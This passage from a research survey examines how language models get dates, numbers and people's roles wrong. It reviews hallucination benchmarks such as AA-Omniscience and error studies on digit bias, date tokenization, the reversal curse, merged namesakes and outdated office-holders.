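These errors are hard to attribute to facts missing from the training data. They fit better with theories of limited memory, though this evidence depends on the assumption that the models were trained on Wikipedia. Training on a page once also doesn't guarantee that a model stores its contents.

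Another HalluLens test asks about animals and products that don't exist, such as a species called *Penapis lusitanica*, so any specific detail in the response is invented. Llama 3.1 405B failed to abstain 7% of the time, GPT-4o 42% and the small Mistral 7B 86%. Llama did better than GPT-4o here, although GPT-4o gave more right answers to questions about real facts. Readiness to answer helps a model on those questions but hurts it on this test.

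### Current standings on AA-Omniscience

The 2024 and 2025 scores are now out of date. The most detailed results for more recent models come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025. GPT-5 wrote the 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in law, health, business, software and other fields. The answers are short and exact, such as dates, names, numbers and places. Before each question, the model is told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

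The benchmark adds a fourth grade for answers that are right but not at the required level of detail. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The 2025 grader instructions are not entirely consistent about figures. Under them, the grader accepts "100.2 million" when the correct answer is 100 million, but marks "28.1 million" as partially correct when the correct answer is 28 million, because the response adds detail.

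Two formulas summarise the grades:

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (partially right + wrong + not attempted)

The net score is the penalty rule with *p* = 1, so answering raises the expected score when the model's confidence is above 50%. At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth. The top model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

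In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) updated the benchmark to version 1.1. It dropped questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and rewrote ambiguous ones. These changes lowered scores by two points on average. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, each model now answers each of 3,000 private questions once, without tools.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks models on the revised version. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, followed by two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%.

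Fable 5.1's hallucination rate follows from its other two scores. If 68% of its responses were right and the net score was 46, then 22% were wrong, which leaves 10% partially right or not attempted. Of the 32% that were not right, 22 points were wrong answers, and 22/32 is about 69%. The same algebra gives the missing numbers for Carbon. Per 1,000 questions, and with GPT-5 from the 2025 paper for comparison, the results are approximately:

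| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), original questions | 390 | 494 | 116 | 81% | −10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 680 | 220 | 100 | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 585 | 45 | 370 | 11% | 54 |

A model can have both high accuracy and a high hallucination rate because the rate excludes questions it answered correctly. Fable 5.1's rate is not far below GPT-5's, but it gave fewer than half as many wrong answers because there were far fewer questions it didn't answer correctly. Its rate still shows that, on those questions, it usually gave a false answer instead of abstaining.

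The choice between Fable 5.1 and Carbon again comes down to the penalty. Fable 5.1 knows more, or at least produces more right answers, and comes out ahead if a false answer costs less than about half of what a right one is worth. With any higher penalty Carbon wins. About 93% of the answers that Carbon committed to were right, so it would have a positive score even with a penalty of 9, the bar that every model missed on SimpleQA in 2024. Fable 5.1 would score −130 per 100 questions. (The two benchmarks use different questions, so this is only a rough measure of progress.)

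A model can also have a very low rate of false answers but only modest knowledge. Argon gave false answers to between 2% and 4% of all questions, yet it was outside the top three on net score, which is possible only if it got fewer than half of the questions right.

The top of these standings may already be out of date. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon in the top three of Artificial Analysis' overall index on 18 November, but gave no ranking for AA-Omniscience.

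Kalai and colleagues think adding a few tests that penalise guessing is not enough, because hundreds of others still reward it. They want the main scoreboards to change. Artificial Analysis has gone some way towards this. Its overall index, which developers watch closely, gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to a low hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed that model's rise on an earlier version of the index partly to fewer hallucinations, so declining to answer can now improve a headline score. But the weight is small, and most of the index measures coding, scientific and office work.

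### How prompts and question choice shape the rates

How often a model declines to answer depends partly on the prompt. The research group Epoch AI runs SimpleQA Verified itself and reports plain accuracy. When given only the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*. Their accuracy scores therefore reflected willingness to guess as well as knowledge. In August 2026 the group began adding an instruction that opens "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asks for a single best guess. Across the models it retested, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%.

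Epoch AI asks models to guess, so accuracy compares what they can produce, whereas AA-Omniscience tells them to hold back, so wrong answers show how well they follow that advice. Neither instruction matches ordinary use, in which people ask for a date without saying how much a mistake would matter. Running a model on the same questions under both instructions would give an estimate of how often its guesses are right, which a single run can't provide.

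The choice of questions matters at least as much. Trainers kept a SimpleQA question only if a model had failed on it. Haas and colleagues then removed questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all answered correctly. Artificial Analysis also filters for difficulty. A wrong-answer rate of 22% on such a test is therefore not the share of false dates and figures in everyday answers, which would be lower for well-known subjects and could be higher for someone who asks only about minor local officials.

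*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports on a newer test, Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models get easy questions right every time. The best score was 92.4%, for a model from another company. The exam includes simple arithmetic, so the remaining 7.6% does not measure how often that model fabricates facts. The result suggests that a model that usually answers an easy question correctly may still fail when asked it again.

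Short questions also leave out most of what models write. Wei and colleagues say it is an open question whether a model that gives accurate short answers also writes accurate long ones. A user who asks for a biography of Harrowgate doesn't ask for each date separately, so the number of dates included depends on the model. AA-Omniscience's questions are also all in English, and many come from American and British sources.

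For dates, figures and roles, the main gap is in how researchers report results. Haas and colleagues rebalanced the answer types partly so that a model with a specific weakness, such as dates, would not score unduly low. They publish the share of each type (22% dates, 20% people and 19% numbers, by Epoch AI's count) but not how the models scored on each. Artificial Analysis breaks its results down by field, such as law or health, so each score mixes years with names and quantities.

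Scores could be broken down by answer type, since the benchmark labels each question that way and Epoch AI makes its logs available with every question, response and grade. But with around 200 questions of each type, a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so only large differences between dates, people and numbers would stand out. A plain error rate for dates would also treat all wrong dates alike, as the singleton theory does.

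## Error analyses: how wrong dates and figures are distributed

Some researchers have measured the size and direction of models' errors as well as their frequency. If Edwin Harrowgate was born in 1874, an answer of 1875 suggests that the model has stored something about his birth date, whereas 1574 looks more like a guess.

### Years, months and days

The most direct evidence on dates comes from Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*. They collected short descriptions of major events from Wikipedia's year pages, covering 1750 to 2023, and removed any description that contained a year. They then asked six models when the events happened, using 3,000 events for each level of precision. (The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.)

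| Model | Year right | Month right | Day right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.8% | 17.9% | 13.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.5% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 62.9% | 22.2% | 24.6% |
| Jamba 1.5 52B | 75.4% | 30.9% | 36.0% |
| Command R+ 104B | 75.5% | 47.2% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4 | 77.0% | 56.3% | 56.3% |

Every model did worse on days than on years. GPT-4 lost about a quarter of its accuracy and Llama three quarters. Llama must still have stored the exact dates of many of these events, because adding a random day to a year it knew would succeed only once in 365 times. The events are all prominent enough to appear on a Wikipedia year page.

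The month scores are less reliable. An answer with the wrong month can't have the right full date, yet Qwen and Jamba scored higher on full dates than on months. Jamba's gap is too large to be chance in samples of this size. A matching error is more likely, because the models wrote dates in many formats and the researchers had to build their own program to compare them with the answer key.

Wallat and colleagues plotted the size of Llama 3.1 8B's errors in dating events. The model gave the exact year for 53% of the events, and most of its other answers were fairly close. The worst was off by more than 300 years, so it must have fallen outside the 273-year period the events span. Many of the wrong years were too recent.

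A lean towards recent years would make sense if the training text covers them more. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) offers some indirect support. Models were only 25% to 54% as accurate on questions about superseded medical guidelines as on questions about current ones. But they did not have to date anything, so the direct evidence that language models date events too late comes from one small model.

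Stronger models also attach the wrong date to something they otherwise recall. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) asked models about 100 past events from the prediction market Kalshi. For a question about the top of the Billboard Hot 100 in July 2023, a model correctly recalled the song and the change at number one, but got the date of the change wrong. The errors varied by subject, and GPT-5 was right about every economic and political event it claimed to remember.

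### Testing a fact against right and wrong years

A job or a marriage lasts for years, so a statement about it can be correct for many dates. In *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025) built TimeStress, a test of 2,003 popular facts that have a start and an end, such as Barack Obama's presidency.

The model does not write an answer in this test. The researchers give it a question that begins with a date, such as "In 2011, who was the president of the USA?", and read off the probability it assigns to "Barack Obama". They then replace 2011 with a year in which that answer is wrong, such as 1998. The model wins the comparison if

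Pr(answer | question, right year) > Pr(answer | question, wrong year)

A model whose probabilities were unrelated to the date would win about half of its comparisons. Of the 18 open models tested, the top five won between 72% and 83%. The largest model, a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, did best.

Ammar Khodja and colleagues also counted the facts for which a model won every comparison. The best model, Gemma 2 27B, did so for only 6% of the facts. But this measure is very strict. Each fact has on average 11 right dates and 74 wrong ones, split equally between years, months and days, which makes roughly 270 comparisons. A model that won each comparison independently with a probability of 99% would win all of them for only about 7% of the facts.

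The researchers also measured how far the losing dates were from the middle of the period when the fact was true, in multiples of that period's length. If Harrowgate was treasurer from 1900 to 1910, a date 10 years from the middle of his term has a distance of 1, and a date 30 years from it has a distance of 3. The table covers facts on which a model won at least 95% of its comparisons. The researchers sampled wrong dates evenly out to a distance of 5, and the last column is calculated from that sampling.

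| Distance from the true period | Share of lost comparisons | Share of all wrong dates tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 28% | about 89% |
| 3 or more | 9% | about 44% |

Most losses therefore involve dates close to the true period. The rest are harder to explain, because someone who knew roughly when Harrowgate was treasurer would not place him in the job 30 years too early. When the researchers put the questions in a chat format, the share of distant errors rose slightly.

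Near misses also appear in a larger model. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) asked GPT-4.1 whether US presidents could have encountered particular events and technologies. The model was right 99.8% of the time in one balanced version of the test. One of its errors was to answer that photography was possible during the presidency of John Quincy Adams, who left office in 1829, a decade before photography became practical.

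TimeStress treats the years in which a fact began or ended as a separate group, because the fact held for only part of them. Andrew Johnson, for example, became US president in April 1865. Models gave the answer a much higher probability for these years than for wrong years. This is partly to be expected, since Johnson was president for most of 1865. Another reason may be that texts mention the year someone takes or leaves office more often than the years in between, which Ammar Khodja and colleagues suggest but did not test.

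It is also unclear whether a model asked for Harrowgate's dates as treasurer would favour 1900 or 1910, because TimeStress supplies the date and tests the answer. A model that can recall a fact in one direction often cannot recall it in the other. Wallat and colleagues took facts for which a model could name the right person or team for a given year, and asked for the dates instead. The models failed on 47% to 68% of these facts.

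### Error types in older models

Wallat, Jatowt and Anand (2024) had already sorted time-related errors into types in *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models*. They studied models that are now obsolete, including Alpaca 7B and OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Most of their questions included the year, and the model had to supply a name.

- In a temporal shift, the model gives the answer for a neighbouring period. Asked which film won seven Oscars in 1994, one model named *Forrest Gump*, which won its Oscars a year later. The answer was *Schindler's List*.
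- In temporal inertia, an old fact crowds out a newer one. A model placed the American footballer Tom Brady at the New England Patriots in 2020, after he had left for Tampa Bay.
- In time invariance, the answer is the same whatever the year. One model had Cristiano Ronaldo playing for Real Madrid in every year.

Across three models, the estimated rates were 4% to 6% for shifts, 9% to 19% for inertia and 21% to 67% for invariance. The denominators differ, so these percentages can't be added. The models were also much worse at questions beginning with "when" than at those beginning with "who" or "where". On "when" questions, text-davinci-003 did no better than Alpaca, despite being about 25 times as large.

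These rates are weak evidence about current models, but the types are still useful for describing errors. A shift can look like pure invention until someone checks the neighbouring years.

### Small digits in wrong figures

Research on figures has concentrated on digits. In many collections of real-world numbers, such as populations and company accounts, the first digit is far more often 1 than 9. Benford's law gives the probability of each first digit *d* from 1 to 9:

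*P*(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

Benford's law predicts that about 30.1% of numbers begin with 1 and 4.6% with 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, asked whether models learn this imbalance from their training text and repeat it where it doesn't apply. They first checked a 22.4-terabyte corpus used to train open models and found that its digits followed the law closely.

They then built a benchmark of seven kinds of arithmetic problem, including multiplication, simple equations and number sequences. They chose the problems so that each digit from 0 to 9 appears equally often in the correct answers. An unbiased model would therefore write each digit about 10% of the time. The six open models they tested wrote too many small digits, especially 1. In Mistral 7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits, and 8 and 9 were rare.

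The imbalance was stronger in the errors. For each wrong answer, Shao and colleagues found the first digit that differed from the correct one. If the answer was 583 and the model wrote 513, that digit would be 1. In Mistral 7B's errors, these digits came close to Benford's distribution for first digits. Copying real numbers would produce a weaker skew, because Benford's law is much flatter for later digits. The second digit is 1 about 11.4% of the time and 9 about 8.5%. The result looks more like a general preference for small digits that takes over when the model is uncertain.

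To test for a cause, the researchers looked for neurons (small computing units inside a model) whose output favoured the digit 1. They switched off the top 0.01% of these whenever a model was writing a digit. The models then wrote fewer 1s. On one task, the share of 1s in Mistral 7B's answers fell from 21.6% to 10.7%.

The change affected correctness much less. Across four models and four tasks, it corrected between 0.18% and 5.05% of the answers, but overall accuracy moved by between −1.42 and +1.34 percentage points. For Qwen2.5 7B on one task, it corrected 4.96% of the answers while accuracy fell by 0.8 points, so it must have turned nearly 6% from right to wrong. Shao and colleagues take the corrections as evidence that digit bias causes some errors, since most of the corrected answers had contained a wrong small digit. The experiment shows that these neurons affect how often a model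 writes 1, but it is weaker evidence that they explain many wrong answers, because almost any disturbance to a model will correct some answers and spoil others.

These experiments tested arithmetic in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. None asked a model to recall a figure, such as the size of Harrowgate's gift. The same preference for a first digit of 1 might influence a model's guess at an unknown amount. But real amounts tend to follow Benford's law, so the preference would make the guess slightly better. It would also make invented figures harder to catch with the digit tests that auditors use to look for fraud.

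### One wrong digit

Language models make different addition errors from a careless person, who may be out by one or two. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, give the example of 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833. A model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834.

Llama 3 8B answered 5,000 sums of seven numbers each, and most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. On sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had just one wrong digit, and often it was not the last. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern on sums of 20 numbers.

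This is probably because the model represents each digit separately. Levy and Geva trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations, to recover numbers from Llama 3 8B. Probes that read each digit separately recovered the whole number 91% of the time, while a probe that read the number as a single value succeeded less than 1% of the time. Llama 3 has a separate token for every number up to 999, so its tokenization did not force it to represent numbers digit by digit.

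Newer models still make such errors when counting. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Gemini 3.7 Flash miscounted long lists by exactly 100, so the last digit was still right. Gemma 4 26B's most common wrong answer was 10 too low, while GPT-5.4 was never off by 50 or 100.

The evidence so far comes from addition and counting tasks. If recalled figures go wrong in the same way, with one digit changed, a vote total of 14,382 could become 12,382. This error would be hard to spot by eye because the figure looks exact and most of its digits are correct.

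### Recalled figures and round numbers

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, did ask for remembered figures. They put questions about ten kinds of quantity, such as river lengths, stadium capacities and city populations, to ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each question came in three wordings, and the researchers measured how far the answers spread:

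spread = standard deviation ÷ mean

Answers of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 have a spread of about 0.4. The smaller models' answers generally varied more with the wording, which suggests that many were estimates. They were often useful estimates, though. When the researchers ranked pairs by a model's own figures, they got the order right more often than the model did when asked directly which was larger. (If an answer contained several numbers, the program took the one closest to the truth, which flatters the models.)

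Models may store years and quantities differently. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) found that the internal activations of small Llama models tracked people's birth years more systematically than the populations of places. One reason could be that a birth year never changes, while sources give different populations for the same city.

Whether models invent round figures depends on the task. In *One Size Fits None* (2026), models recommended how to divide an investment. Without web search, 89% to 100% of their percentages were multiples of 5. With search, the share for the GPT-5.4 models fell to 63% to 69%. *CBEval* (2024) found a similar preference when a model graded essays out of 100. But in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), where models picked a number, those trained to follow instructions avoided round ones. In the range up to 100, they almost never chose a multiple of 10, while base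 models did so about as often as chance would predict.

None of these three tasks involved recalling a fact, so they do not show whether a fabricated figure is usually rounder or more exact than the true one. The evidence for false precision consists of anecdotes, such as the invented 27% in the summary of Illingworth's paper and the "exact" visitor count for Edinburgh Castle that was wrong in its last two digits.

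Models may also favour default dates such as 1 January. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for a birthday three times, one of its answers was 1 January. Three random dates would include it less than 1% of the time, but the researchers chose this example because it was striking. Some databases enter 1 January when they have only the year, which could lead models to repeat it. An easy test would be to ask a model for the birthdays of several thousand obscure people and count how often each date appears.

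### Dates cut into pieces

Models process dates as tokens, and the boundaries between tokens can fall inside the day, month or year. GPT-4o and Llama 3 split 10271606, a compact form of 27 October 1606, into 102, 716 and 06. Qwen and Gemma use one token per digit.

Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, scored how badly different models split dates into tokens. The score rises when a split cuts through the year, month or day, when separators are lost, and when there are extra tokens. Accuracy tended to be lower where the score was higher, with a correlation of −0.61 across six models and four historical periods, and −0.42 across six models and six date formats. GPT-4o mini, for instance, got 71.2% right with dates written like 27/10/1606 and 61.2% without the slashes.

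These correlations don't prove that splitting causes the errors. Old dates are also rarer in training text, and the models differ in size. Larger models recovered from bad splits at an earlier stage of processing. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2026) found a very strong link between splitting and errors in date arithmetic for Hausa (−0.97) and Arabic (−0.89), but only a weak one for English (−0.17), so splitting probably explains little of the error in English.

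Both papers tested reading and calculating with dates. In recall, tokens could matter for another reason, because a model commits to the first part of a year before it writes the rest. Llama 3 would split 1874 into the tokens 187 and 4, so it would get the decade wrong only if it got the first token wrong. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) found that giving 16 open models only the correct first token of an answer fixed a large share of their closed-book errors. The result covers answers in general, so the size of the effect for years is unknown.

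Some date errors appear only when models use a non-Western calendar. Japan counts years by imperial era, and the Heisei era ended in its 31st year. *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?* (2025) reports that models produced years such as "Heisei 37" when doing arithmetic with Japanese dates. When asked for birth years in the Japanese form, they often gave Western years, even after three examples of the right format.

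### The patterns side by side

Much of this evidence comes from small or old models. The evidence for the lean towards recent years comes only from Llama 3.1 8B, and the evidence for the excess of small digits comes from models of up to 9 billion parameters. The error types from 2024 are based on models that are no longer in use. Only the tests of counting and investment advice include models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The examples about Harrowgate and the vote total are invented.

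| Pattern | Example | Evidence | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right year, wrong day | Harrowgate born on 12 May 1874, not 9 March | Measured on recalled dates by Wallat and colleagues in 2025 | Six, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4 |
| Year too recent | An event of 1874 placed in 1890 | Measured on recalled dates in the same study | Llama 3.1 8B only |
| Date far from the true period | Harrowgate as treasurer 30 years too early | Measured from probabilities by Ammar Khodja and colleagues | 18 open models, up to 70B |
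| Pull of first and last years | 1865 for Andrew Johnson's presidency | Higher probability than wrong years; the explanation is a hypothesis | The same 18 |
| Answer from a neighbouring year | *Forrest Gump* for the 1994 Oscars | Measured by Wallat and colleagues in 2024 | Obsolete models only |
| Too many small digits | 513 for 583 | Measured in arithmetic by Shao and colleagues | Small open models only |
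| One wrong digit | 823 for 833 | Measured in addition by Levy and Geva, with similar errors in counting | Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o; newer models for counting |
| Round numbers | 25% of an investment | Measured in advice and grading, but reversed when models pick a number | Includes GPT-5.4 |
| Errors linked to split dates | 102, 716, 06 for 27 October 1606 | Correlation in reading and arithmetic, weak in English | Mostly open models up to 14B |
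| Impossible dates | "Heisei 37" | Measured in arithmetic with Japanese dates | Several models, including Japanese ones |
| Default to 1 January | A birthday that is really in autumn | Anecdote | DeepSeek-V3 |
| False precision | 2,111,532 visitors instead of 2,111,578 | Anecdote | Individual answers |

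## Error analyses: how people and organisations are given the wrong role

Researchers can measure how far a wrong year is from the right one, but roles have no such scale. If a model wrongly names Edwin Harrowgate's brother as treasurer of Wexcombe Infirmary, it is more useful to ask where the wrong name or post came from. General taxonomies help little with this. Cossio's, for instance, has an entry for "amalgamated" hallucinations but none for wrong roles. The evidence is scattered over several lines of research, most of which cover only one way that models get roles wrong.

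### A better-known name displaces a lesser-known one

In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote a paper called "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures". The model named Kaplan, who wrote a different and much more famous paper on scaling laws. The researchers call this knowledge overshadowing, where a common fact in the training data suppresses a rarer one and the model combines true statements into a false one.

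In their account, two groups of true statements share most of their wording. Group A is common and group B is rare. A prompt from group B contains a few words that set it apart, but these carry too little weight, so the model completes the shared wording with A's answer. The measure of the effect is

*R* = share of B prompts that get A's answer ÷ share of A prompts that get A's answer

The relative popularity, *P*, is the number of A statements in the training data divided by the number of B statements. The relative length, *L*, is the length of the B prompt divided by the length of the part that distinguishes it from the A prompt. A model completed the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is" with Kim Jong Un. Only one of the prompt's seven words, "singer", distinguishes it from a prompt about the country's politicians, so *L* is 7.

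Zhang and colleagues report that the error rate rises with the logarithm of relative popularity:

*R* = α log(*P*/*P*₀)

Here α and *P*₀ are constants fitted to the results. Each doubling of *P* adds the same amount to the rate, so going from 2:1 to 4:1 raises it as much as going from 50:1 to 100:1. Formulas of the same form hold for relative length and model size.

To test this, the researchers trained models on strings of randomly chosen tokens, which let them set every ratio exactly, from 2:1 to 100:1. They used the fitted curves to predict how often models of up to 13 billion parameters would make errors after fine-tuning on invented facts. On average, the predictions were off by 8.0% of the actual rate, so if the actual rate was 50%, a typical prediction would have been 46% or 54%.

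This is good evidence that an imbalance in the data can cause errors even when every training statement is true, but it is much weaker evidence about how many real role errors arise this way. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure popularity precisely in natural text, and they give only single examples for large commercial models.

Their finding that larger models overshadow more should also be read with caution. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 open models on obscure facts and found that accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. Both results could be true if larger models store more rare facts but are more likely to substitute a more popular related fact when they fail, though neither study checked this.

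Results on real questions are mixed. In *Popular but Wrong* (2025), roughly 40% to 70% of models' wrong answers named something more popular than the correct answer. If wrong answers were on average as popular as right ones, the figure would be 50%, so the lower end of that range does not support displacement. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (2024) sorted 200 errors by hand and found no significant link between the type of error and the popularity of the fact.

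Models also make errors about famous subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that in Llama 3 8B, errors that rest on a strong association occur mainly with popular subjects. A warning that appeared only for obscure names would miss most of these errors.

### Two people merged into one

If two men are called Edwin Harrowgate, a model has to work out from context which statements are about which man. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, tested this with 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by an average of 4.6 people or other entries. They gave models five Wikipedia passages, possibly about different namesakes, and asked for a biography.

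In a biography generated by Llama 2 13B, Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The biography merged two men of that name into one fictitious person, with the birth year of a swimmer and the death year of a man in American football.

FActScore, a common scoring method, doesn't detect when a text merges two people with the same name, because it splits the text into short claims and checks them one at a time. Chiang and Lee's version, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then matches each group to one real person and checks the whole group against that person's page. If a biography of Harrowgate contained ten claims, six true only of the treasurer and four true only of a cricketer with the same name, it would score 100% on FActScore and 60% on D-FActScore.

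Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Real people drawn on, per text | People a reader would see, per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.7 | 1.3 |

ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each namesake. Llama almost always wrote a single one, whatever the passages contained. Llama scored higher than Tulu on the old score because it copied its sources more closely, but lower on the new one because it was worse at telling people apart.

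These models are obsolete and worked from supplied passages, so the results don't show how often current models merge people from memory. They do count against the idea that models simply favour the most famous namesake. When a biography covered only one of several namesakes in the passages, that person had the most-viewed Wikipedia page of the group in 45% to 55% of cases, about the same as picking at random between two people.

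Models can confuse people even when their names are different. In *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026), a model had to name the speakers in transcripts of public meetings. It often attributed one participant's words to another. In 86% of the mismatches examined, the wrong name appeared elsewhere in the transcript.

### The two sides of a relation

"Harrowgate gave £12,000 to the infirmary" and "The infirmary gave £12,000 to Harrowgate" contain the same words, so a model that relies mainly on which words go together has little basis for choosing the correct one. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (2024) measured the probability that several models assigned to such sentences. Swapping the two participants affected this probability less than replacing one of them, and had no effect for the smallest GPT-2 model. The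 test covers only reading, so it shows how a swap could go undetected but not how often models write one.

The better-known finding about direction is the reversal curse, named by Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on made-up facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When the training sentences put the description first, the model supplied the name from the description 96.7% of the time. When they put the name first, it almost never did, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one.

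"The Reversal Curse" tested GPT-4 on the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and GPT-4 named a parent correctly 79% of the time. When given the parent from each of these pairs and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when asked about her. Models could easily reverse a fact that was in the prompt, so the weakness lies in recall.

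One explanation, which *DiffER* (2026) summarises, is that the layers that store facts work like a dictionary, so the model can look up a value by its key but not a key by its value. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards with the names left intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions. They expect the problem to persist through ordinary training on trillions of tokens because many facts are rare, and a fact that appears only once appears in only one order.

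Two papers support the idea that models learn each direction of a fact separately. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model trained in only one direction, the right answer to the reversed question has no advantage over a wrong one. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) finds that remedies work only if training also makes the model predict the entity it would otherwise start from. Even then, the model seems to store two entries for the fact.

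The GPT-4 figures are now mainly of historical interest, but direction still matters for obscure people. Many benchmark questions give a role and ask for the name, while a local history is more likely to start from the name. The reversal curse also differs from a swapped relation. A model that can't get from "treasurer of Wexcombe Infirmary" to Harrowgate has failed to retrieve a name, and it may guess one or give none. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) also warns that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". For example, if Harrowgate was a treasurer, it doesn't follow that a given treasurer was Harrowgate.

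### Former office-holders

Training text covers many years, so three successive treasurers may each appear in it as the current one. The longest-serving will often have the most mentions, and the newest may have very few. Wallat and colleagues found a sign of this in 2024. On questions about changing facts, such as a player's team or a country's head of government, models were most accurate for 2015 to 2017 and then became less accurate towards 2020, although their training data ran to 2021 or later.

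A model may also name the previous holder of a post even when it has stored the new one. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) collected 8,746 changes of head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson and head coach. They compared the probabilities that four small open models gave to the old and new names. The old name scored higher in 53% to 54% of cases, but that figure includes many posts the models knew little about.

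The researchers then kept only the changes for which a model could produce the new name when the question included a date. Of these, 4% to 10% were true conflicts, in which the model preferred the old name without the date and the new name with it. Putting a date in front of the question recovered the new name in 61% to 81% of the conflicts. This result is less impressive because the researchers had selected these cases by their response to a dated question. Even in the model with the highest rate, conflicts made up only about 7% of all the changes, so they don't explain most outdated preferences.

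Heads of state had the highest conflict rate in every model, at 7% to 24%, though the benchmark has only 183 changes of head of state. Separate results for each type of post are rare and useful, because the average hides this difference.

In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) let six open models answer freely and compared each reply with a full list of past holders. Llama 2, whose training data ended in September 2022, named Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, although he had left in 2020. The table totals the paper's counts for posts and ownerships that had changed hands since the models were trained.

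| Wrong answer | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Holder at the end of the training data | 396 | 13% |
| Holder who had already left by then | 454 | 15% |
| Name that matched no recorded holder | 2,139 | 72% |

Only the first row fits the usual view that a model's knowledge stops at its cutoff date. Unmatched names made up more than half of these wrong answers for every model, though only 52% for Gemma 2 9B. These names may belong to real people. For example, Llama 2 named Bilić as the coach of the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva. This looks like displacement, since Slaven Bilić is a real and much better-known Croatian coach. Some names may also have gone unmatched because the matching program treated ambiguous names as no match.

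Models seem to give a different mix of answers about more famous posts. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, asked base models about 18 recurring facts such as the latest US president. The models gave the current answer 4% of the time, an older real one 81% of the time and an invented one 15% of the time. Models may name a former holder when they have stored one and guess when they haven't, but this explanation is tentative because the studies used different models and prompts. Audits of chatbots' answers about the news have also found wrong office-holders.

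### Posts invented to complete a biography

Academic biographies follow a pattern of degree, doctorate, first post, supervisor and prizes. A model that has learned this pattern can fill each place with something of the right type, just as it can put a year after "born on 9 March".

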